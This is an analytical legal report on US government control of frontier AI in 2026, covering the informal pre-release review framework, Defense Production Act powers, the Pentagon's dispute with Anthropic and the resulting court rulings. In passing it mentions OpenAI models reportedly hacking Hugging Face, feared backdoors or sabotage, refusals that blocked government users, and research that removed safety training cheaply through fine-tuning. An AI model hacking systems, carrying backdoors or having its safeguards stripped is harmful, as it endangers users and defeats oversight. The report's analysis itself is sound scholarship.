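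The framework excludes open-weight models and expressly does not restrict them once they are released. This is odd for a security policy, because published weights are the only kind of release that nobody can recall. The exclusion may reflect the doubtful legal basis for restricting publication, or the influence of companies that favour open models. A developer that dislikes the review can avoid it by publishing its weights, though it would lose most of the revenue from selling access.

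No public list shows which companies have agreed to the framework. It is separate from the one-page accord that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, that accord commits companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and sets up no government review of releases. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes, though, that the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks a public promise. The commission could hardly do the same for promises in the framework, because consumers have never seen it.

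The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article. He listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to its text and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What informal control gains and costs

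Speed is the best argument for the arrangement. When Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to pass a basic law on advanced AI, but it still hasn't. The White House needed only days to arrange the limited release of GPT-5.6. A short delay can be especially valuable for cybersecurity, because banks, hospitals and power grid operators can use the model to find and fix their own flaws before attackers get it.

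Flexibility matters too, because earlier rules and bills set their thresholds by the computing power used in a training run, and such thresholds go out of date. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that more efficient methods produce the same abilities with less computing power, and that further training can add dangerous abilities with little extra computing power. Officials who test the model itself avoid this problem. They also have good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn which weaknesses worry the government most.

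That is a reason to classify the tests, but not to hide the rules. De Mooy points out that export controls have long included published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. The framework could likewise specify which abilities trigger a review, when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end. Without published rules, a developer can't predict whether its model will qualify. Small companies are worse off, because those that officials did not brief may not know enough to take part, as Semafor reports.

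Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes hypothetical cases in which officials give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company while letting a rival go ahead because the president's family has invested in it. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have been approved and that no criteria for choosing them are public, so a rejected company would have trouble showing that officials had treated it unfairly. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the worry more plausible, because the same administration was deciding whether Anthropic's models could return.

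The arrangement may also discourage developers from reporting dangers. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny of AI. David Sacks complained that Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Another developer could respond by describing its next model more modestly or testing it less thoroughly. OpenAI still rated Astra "critical" two months after the government had held back a less capable model, which is evidence against a strong effect so far. But this is only one case, and outsiders can't see the warnings that companies withhold.

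Public reporting could reduce this incentive by making it riskier for companies to stay silent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the final framework has no process for reporting real-world incidents to the public, even those that happen before a model's release. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, 2026).

### When does pressure become unlawful?

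American officials may ask companies to do things, argue with them and criticise them publicly, but may not threaten to use state power to suppress speech. The leading case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because it supported gun rights. Vullo had allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it helped her campaign against gun groups.

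The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A court must ask whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. It considers the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat of punishment.

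The public evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 request because it felt threatened. Lutnick had just shown that he could take a model off the market, which made any request he supported more threatening. But no report describes an official warning OpenAI of consequences, and the company called its participation voluntary.

A larger difficulty is that *Vullo* protects speech, while the officials were worried about hacking. It is still unsettled whether releasing a model counts as speech. A developer would have a much better claim if officials made release conditional on how the model answered political questions.

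Where speech is not involved, an official may usually threaten to do what the law allows, and prosecutors and regulators routinely settle cases on that basis. A developer would then have to show that the threatened order itself was unlawful. That would reopen the dispute over whether access to a model is an export, and the developer would also face the very demanding standard that courts apply to challenges to Commerce's decisions.

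*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it harder for anyone else to sue. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake, to seek an injunction. The Court found that the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and that the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure was likely to cause future removals. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

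A start-up left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would also have to show that it was excluded because of officials rather than OpenAI's own caution. Its evidence would be better than the *Murthy* plaintiffs' because OpenAI publicly attributed the restriction to the government. But the preview lasted only two weeks, and a court won't usually forbid something that has already ended. Damages are also hard to win. After Vullo's case returned to the lower courts, an appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The developer would have the strongest standing to sue, but it would also risk the most because the same officials will review its next model.

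### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the government formal powers over frontier models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of 4 December 2026.

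| Arrangement | Can the government block a model? | Distinctive features | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Not under the order itself | Voluntary review for up to 30 days; joint choice of early users | In use, with its terms unpublished |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Yes | No binding federal safety standards | Proposed; revised since its introduction |
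| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to making the treatment of GPT-5.6 a legal requirement. Under it, OpenAI would have needed approval to launch, and a refusal would have been a formal decision that courts could review, unless Congress exempted such decisions from review as it did for export controls. The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond the present arrangement by placing evaluators inside companies, where they could see problems during training that a review shortly before release would miss.

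The FRONTIER Act would give the government a clear power to stop a dangerous model, which Commerce lacked in June. But without binding safety standards, developers might still have trouble predicting when officials would use that power. De Mooy's proposals suggest that a law would also need a maximum review period, release by default when it expires, written reasons for any restriction and an appeal to a different authority.

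Any of these proposals that members have introduced will lapse in early January, as will the remote-access bills. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to Astra in about ten weeks, so the informal system would probably handle several more generations of models before then. A statute wouldn't necessarily end informal bargaining, because a regulator with undisputed power to block a release would have even more influence when it only asked for a delay.

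## Can a government force a company to supply or change its model?

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic supply its model, Claude, on military terms, four months before the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from the company's models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if the company kept two restrictions on military use of Claude. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that weapons makers would get steel and aluminium before other buyers. It is the main American law that lets officials order a private company to do business with them. No court has decided whether it also lets them dictate the terms of a software sale or make a company change its software.

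### How a rated order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president two powers. The first, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, is to require a company to accept a contract it is capable of performing and to perform it ahead of its other work. The second is to allocate, or ration, materials, services and facilities.

Agencies use the priority power by placing rated orders, which are purchase orders that carry a rating, a delivery date and a statement that the order is for national defence. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government’s Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021) explains that orders rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before unrated work. If two orders of equal rank conflict, the company fills the one with the earlier delivery date, even if the other arrived first. A company that needs parts or services to fill a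 rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

Computing power is an AI developer's scarcest resource, and a rated order for API access would put military requests ahead of commercial ones when the servers were full. The developer would pass the rating on to the cloud company that owned the servers. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) says that agencies already use this power regularly, including for software, and that nobody disputed the power in February.

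The allocation power is broader and much less tested. Officials used it to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rozenshtein cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government had otherwise hardly used the power since the 1950s.

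### When a company can refuse

BIS, which runs export controls, also runs the rated-order system for industrial goods. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) lets a supplier refuse an order it can't deliver on time, but the supplier must give the earliest date on which it could deliver. It also lets a supplier refuse on five other grounds. Nobody has applied these to a frontier model, so the second column gives their most plausible uses.

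| Ground for refusal | How it might apply to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | The buyer rejects a usage policy that all customers must accept |
| The supplier doesn't sell the item or perform the service | The buyer wants a retrained model, or a copy of the weights from a company that sells only API access |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | The buyer wants an internal model that the developer has never sold |
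| The buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government | A defence contractor with its own models orders access to a rival's |
| Filling the order would break another Commerce Department order under the act or a related law | Commerce has already reserved the same computing power for someone else |

The third ground for refusing an order becomes narrower once a developer starts selling. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a supplier that has sold some of an item to accept rated orders up to the amount, or the share of its production, that it sold in the past two years. A developer that gave a few paying partners early access to an unreleased model might therefore have to give the Pentagon as much access.

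In the Transportation Department's version of these rules, which covers civilian transport, the second ground for refusing an order applies only to a service "not capable of being performed". Anthropic is capable of training a version of Claude without safeguards but doesn't offer one. It could therefore refuse an order for that version under Commerce's wording, but probably not under the Transportation Department's.

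All five grounds apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001) explains that Commerce can issue special directives that take priority over both ratings and compel a supplier to accept an order. A company can therefore use the grounds to refuse a procurement officer's order, but the commerce secretary can override them. To resist a directive, the company would have to argue that the act doesn't authorise it.

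Wilfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, compared with up to 20 years and $1 million for an export violation. The fine alone would be negligible for a frontier developer, but the government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied one would face much larger fines for contempt.

The company would also have a better chance in court against a rated order than against an export control. Unlike the export control statute, the DPA doesn't exclude agencies' orders from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, though it does exempt its regulations from that act's rule-making procedures. A court could therefore set aside a rated order because the agency had misread the law, without having to find that the agency had plainly exceeded its powers.

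According to Route Fifty, the act protects a company from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with a rated order. If a developer cut a hospital's access to a model to fill a rated military order, the hospital couldn't recover damages from the developer. The protection has limits. Companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders during the Vietnam War later paid to settle veterans' claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the act provides only immunity and doesn't require the government to reimburse them. The Court declined to decide how far the immunity extends. The government had argued that the immunity covers only claims by customers whose orders were displaced, which would include the hospital but not the veterans.

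### When the act expires

The DPA's powers are in force as of 5 December 2026, but most will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Congress has always given the act an end date. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports at least 53 renewals since 1950 and a lapse as recently as October and November 2025. If Hegseth had made his threat during that lapse, he could not have carried it out.

When he did make it, the powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law then moved the expiry date in the U.S. Code to 11 December. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

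Another short extension of the DPA seems likely. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senate majority leader John Thune took a procedural step towards a bill combining a new stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. Congress has used both kinds of bill to extend the DPA in the past year. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) says the White House budget office has sent Congress its requests for a stopgap lasting until 31 March 2027. That stopgap would keep the DPA's powers in force only if it included an extension, as the September law did.

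A few provisions never expire, including the protection from liability, so a company that obeyed an order would keep that defence even if Congress failed to renew the others in time.

A longer renewal might narrow the president's power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the act to 2031 but allow the president to use the Title I priority power only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. Under it, the Pentagon couldn't have relied only on a judgement that unrestricted use of Claude would promote national defence. But this might have been a small obstacle, because presidents declare emergencies freely and dozens are in force at any time. The bill had no Senate companion as of August and will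 lapse in January unless Congress passes it by then.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon had already awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude was in use on classified systems. In the contract, the Pentagon had agreed to a usage policy that forbade mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum that, according to Rozenshtein, directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Other leading developers reportedly accepted this for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted it for classified work too. Anthropic wouldn't give up its two restrictions.

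Hegseth met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials gave Anthropic until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened, if it refused, to declare it a supply-chain risk and invoke the DPA to keep using its software. The deadline was much shorter than the 180 days in Hegseth's own memorandum or the time companies normally get to accept or reject a rated order, which is ten working days for a DX order and fifteen for a DO order.

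Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He said current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law would let the government assemble commercially available data into detailed records of Americans' lives. The Friday deadline passed without a DPA order. Instead, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

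Rozenshtein points out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without. The Pentagon could answer that Claude was dangerous because the armed forces relied on it while its maker could forbid some uses. That is a coherent reason to worry about a supplier, but it doesn't explain why officials would keep using software they considered a threat to their own systems.

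### Should suppliers set military policy?

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in the uses Anthropic had forbidden, which were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operated without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding the matter.

This is a serious argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon or summon a general to explain its use, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. The company that makes a missile doesn't choose its targets, and few people would want it to, even if they trusted its judgement more than the government's. The armed forces are also already bound by the Constitution and surveillance statutes, which limit spying on Americans, and by a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

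A supplier's veto can also cause problems at critical moments, because contract terms such as "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapon" are imprecise. An officer defending a ship against a swarm of drones can't ask a company's lawyers whether software that selects the next target counts as an autonomous weapon. If every supplier added its own conditions, using a system that combined a dozen companies' products could be lawful and still breach one of their contracts. The few companies able to build frontier models would then have a say in military operations, though no legislature had given them one.

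Anthropic's side has two good replies. First, a maker may know what its product can't safely do. Aircraft manufacturers set operating limits, and an air force that ignores them isn't asserting civilian control over policy. This argument supports the restriction on autonomous weapons, at least while the models are unreliable, much better than the restriction on surveillance. Second, "lawful" offers little protection where the law is out of date. Agencies can buy location data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, and a capable model can combine it with other records about millions of people. The executive branch also initially decides for itself what is lawful.

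The Pentagon's argument is a strong reason to buy from another company, and for Congress to write the rules for military AI, which is Rozenshtein's preferred solution. It is a weaker reason to compel a sale when other companies have accepted the terms, although replacing a model on classified systems takes time and the substitute may be worse.

### The same model on different terms

Rozenshtein says the Pentagon might have demanded either the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions or a Claude that Anthropic had retrained to remove its safeguards. He thinks the first was more likely.

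The government would say that unrestricted Claude is the product Anthropic already sells, with the same weights and abilities, and that only the contract would change. Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the Pentagon would be ordering something the company doesn't supply.

Even if a court accepted the government's view, the priority power would be an awkward basis for the order because it mainly governs which customers are served first. The regulations also let a supplier insist on its regular terms of sale. A usage policy that applies to every customer appears to be such a term, though this would be less clear if Anthropic had relaxed it for others. Commerce could override the objection with a directive, but it would then need to show that the act lets officials change a contract's terms as well as its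 priority.

The allocation power gives the government a stronger argument. It covers "services" as well as materials, and lets the president allocate them "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary or appropriate. Read literally, those conditions could include an end to Anthropic's restrictions. On a narrower reading, Congress was writing about rationing, and the conditions concern how a limited supply is shared out. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, says neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad language somewhat favours the government, which seems right as a reading of the text.

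An order for Anthropic to serve one customer probably wouldn't require the president to find that Claude is scarce. The Congressional Research Service says the president can't use Title I without finding that a material is scarce and critical, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. But the statute requires these findings only when the president wants to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The requirement might otherwise help Anthropic. A finding that Claude was scarce would have been hard to defend when its competitors were offering their models for any lawful use.

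Constitutional objections are weak here. The major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for the most far-reaching powers, so it is a poor fit for a dispute over two clauses in one contract. The order also would not require Anthropic to say anything or to alter the model's answers, and the company could still criticise the uses it had to permit.

Winning on this point might not have given the Pentagon everything it wanted. A new contract would have expanded what it was allowed to ask for, but Claude might still have refused some of those requests because of its training. Officials would then soon have asked for a different model.

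### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude looks much more like an order for a new product. Baker notes that agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed the DPA can force companies to accept contracts for things they don't normally make. He doubts this, because such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law" and isn't. The regulation that lets companies refuse orders for items they don't supply suggests that Commerce has normally read the act more narrowly.

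The act's text gives the government some support, because its definition of services includes the development of a "critical technology item", and officials could describe retraining a model that way. But that definition applies wherever the act uses the word "services". It doesn't settle whether Title I can force a company to develop something, particularly since another part of the act encourages development through loans and purchases.

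The major questions doctrine is a bigger threat to this demand, because the government's reading would let the president order any capable company to invent any product useful to national defence. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against President Trump's emergency tariffs as a recent use of the doctrine. That decision is an imperfect guide, because only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and Justice Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases. The DPA is also openly meant to direct industry, so a court couldn't say that Congress never considered compulsion. Anthropic would do better to argue from the act's text and use the doctrine as support.

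Anthropic's First Amendment claim would be new. The government generally can't force people to express views they reject. If training a model is a series of editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance might force Anthropic to do so. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some of social media companies' choices in arranging other people's posts are protected expression. Several justices doubted how far this extends to automated systems, and Justice Barrett suggested that the protection might weaken as decisions move from people to software. Anthropic's staff write down the values they want Claude to have, which ties its behaviour to human choices more closely than that of an algorithm that learns only what users click on.

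Mark and Scher's view is less helpful to the company. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, because courts give software less protection the more purely functional it is. If so, an order that changed only the weights would raise little First Amendment difficulty. But retraining also requires people to write instructions and examples to teach the model, and forcing them to do so looks more like compelled speech.

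The government's best precedent may be *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). The case concerned a statute that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools excluded military recruiters, as some had done to protest the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute and said Congress could even have required access directly, because the schools remained free to say what they liked about the military's policy. Anthropic could answer that the law schools only had to admit recruiters and send out notices for them, whereas retraining would change something the company had made. Anthropic would have more trouble answering the point that only the Pentagon would use the altered model, so the public would not mistake the model's behaviour for the company's opinion.

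If an order had arrived, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. Complying with the first demand would have done the company little harm, since it only had to suspend a contract term. Retraining takes longer and is harder to undo once the government has the result, so Anthropic would have had more reason to seek the restraining order before doing the work.

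### Apple and the locked iPhones

The closest precedent for compelling a company to write software ended without a final ruling. In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but couldn't risk guessing its passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically.

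The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their existing jurisdiction and consistent with legal principles. Under the test from *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), a court considers how closely the company is connected to the case, whether the order would burden it unreasonably, and whether the government needs its help. In that case, the Supreme Court required a telephone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers, a type of device the company already used in its own business. Apple said it would need six to ten engineers for two to four weeks to create new software that it considered dangerous to its customers. It also argued that forcing the company to write code would be compelled speech.

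On 29 February another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a New York drug case. He wrote that the government wanted him to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The facts were better for the government than in California, because the New York phone ran an older operating system that Apple could already get past without writing new software. In late March the Justice Department told the California court that it had opened the San Bernardino phone with an outside party's help, and it withdrew its request. In April it withdrew the New York request too, after someone supplied the passcode, and no appeals court ruled on either request.

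Rozenshtein thinks the Pentagon would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. The All Writs Act fills gaps in courts' powers, while the DPA expressly authorises the president to compel companies. The New York ruling is still useful to a developer because Orenstein treated Congress's silence as a reason to refuse the government's request, and Congress has not addressed forced redesign in the DPA either. The speech argument remains unresolved because the FBI found other ways into the phones before a higher court could consider it.

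### Retraining without the company's staff

Some Apple engineers told the *New York Times* in March 2016 that they might refuse to write the software or resign if Apple lost. The DPA doesn't solve this problem for the government, because its priority power covers contracts and orders "other than contracts of employment". An order that binds Anthropic therefore doesn't require its researchers to stay.

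The developer's staff would be difficult to replace. To remove a safeguard, they must work out which behaviour to change, produce examples of the new behaviour, adjust the weights and then test what else has changed. The last step needs people who know the model well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and it then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The Pentagon would want to avoid similar side effects in a model that helps plan operations. It would also have trouble proving that reluctant staff had done poor work on purpose, because honest attempts at retraining often give disappointing results.

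Crude changes need far less expertise. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that they could undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's paid customisation service. Government engineers could probably do something similar to Claude without Anthropic's researchers if they had its weights or a comparable service, though they might damage the model in ways they didn't notice.

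To get a copy of Anthropic's model, the U.S. government would need the company's cooperation or a legal way to take the weights. An order for a copy would meet the same objection as an order for a retrained model, which is that Anthropic doesn't sell one. The original Defense Production Act included a separate power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and formally repealed it in 2009, according to the U.S. Code (2023).

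Without a statute, the president would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Black's opinion held that the president needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress and had neither. Congress had considered and rejected allowing such seizures in labour disputes in 1947. The requisition power was still in force in 1952, but the government admitted that it hadn't met the conditions for using it and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

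Justice Jackson's separate opinion has since had more influence. He wrote that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. An order for faster API access would fall in the first category. Seizing Claude's weights would fall in the second or third, depending on whether a court read the repeal of the requisition power as a refusal to allow such seizures or only as routine cleanup of the statutes.

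One surviving seizure power, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy, a category that poorly fits a model used by millions of civilians. The government would also have to pay compensation for whatever it took, and a court would need to set a price for the weights of one of the world's most valuable AI models.

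## Can a government exclude a company that refuses its terms?

Officials stopped buying from Anthropic and then told other companies to stop using Claude, but the Pentagon never used the Defense Production Act against the company. A government is a large customer, so it can pressure a supplier by taking its business elsewhere. It needs little legal authority to do that, but much more to control what other companies buy.

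### Declining to buy and barring others

An agency that dislikes a supplier's terms can let the contract end and hire a competitor. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, call this a routine procurement decision. The agency doesn't have to find that the supplier is dangerous. But the Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the Constitution gives contractors some protection against losing government work over their public statements.

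An exclusion under a supply-chain statute also affects companies that have no dispute with the supplier. If the Pentagon excludes Claude, an aerospace company that uses it to write code for a radar contract must find another model. A secondary boycott goes further and forbids contractors from doing business with the excluded company, even on work unrelated to the government.

Officials tried all of this within a week. On 27 February 2026, President Trump posted an order to federal agencies that gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic runs its models in their data centres. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that the boycott would have cut Anthropic off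 from the computing power it needs to operate. Congress passed a statute when the government wanted comparable restrictions on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

### Two statutes with different definitions

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The first dates from 2010, and the second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The only publicly reported use of either statute had been a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties, and it covered only intelligence agencies' contracts. No court had interpreted either statute.

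| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system or product | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| The harm | Spying, or denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading the system's function | Spying, or denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating the product's function |
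| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
| Supplier's chance to respond | None required before the decision | Before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems, including contractors' work on them | The agency's own contracts, and subcontractors' work on them |
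| Route to court | A federal district court, though the statute limits review if officials restrict disclosure of their reasons | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and no other court |

Neither statute mentions a secondary boycott. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, because each statute has its own procedure for court challenges.

### The California ruling

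Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but held that the section 3252 designation, the secondary boycott and Trump's government-wide ban were unlawful.

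Lin concluded that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had argued that the company might disable or alter Claude during a war, perhaps through a backdoor. The evidence was against this, because Anthropic delivers a finished model and afterwards can't change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The company can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. By the end of the case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company.

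The retaliation claim depended on the government's motive. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same without the speech.

Lin relied largely on officials' own words. In announcing the designation, Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Three days after the announcement, Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, wrote the four-page memorandum justifying the designation. He gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which was a strange thing to write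 if he really thought Anthropic might sabotage military software.

The government said it would have reached the same risk assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. She also read a government filing as conceding that Anthropic couldn't have avoided punishment by accepting the new terms. That inference is weak, since Hegseth had threatened to designate the company if it refused, but the other evidence of motive is strong.

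Lin also held that Anthropic had a constitutional right to be heard before the government acted.

### What does it mean to "manipulate" a model?

A month later, on 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who had also written the *Changji Esquel* opinion on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

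The result depended on the ordinary meaning of two verbs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.) Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. On the majority's reading, this training manipulates the model's design, and each refusal denies the user a function.

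The company's reasons don't matter on this reading. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and called its manipulation of Claude a "certainty" rather than just a risk.

The majority therefore didn't have to decide whether Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military hands. The government had dropped that claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority found it enough that Claude's training had already stopped it from doing things that government users wanted. In the California case, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem once it knew.

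Katsas applied the same reasoning to weapons. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that the Pentagon reasonably worried that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

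The argument is stronger for future models than for the one the Pentagon had. Claude's training includes firm limits, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. But the two restrictions in dispute were only contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them in the military version. Anthropic could train a later version to refuse whatever its contract forbids, and a buyer may reasonably worry about that. Testing would catch many such refusals, though probably not all, because nobody can test every situation. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it fits Anthropic's competitors equally well.

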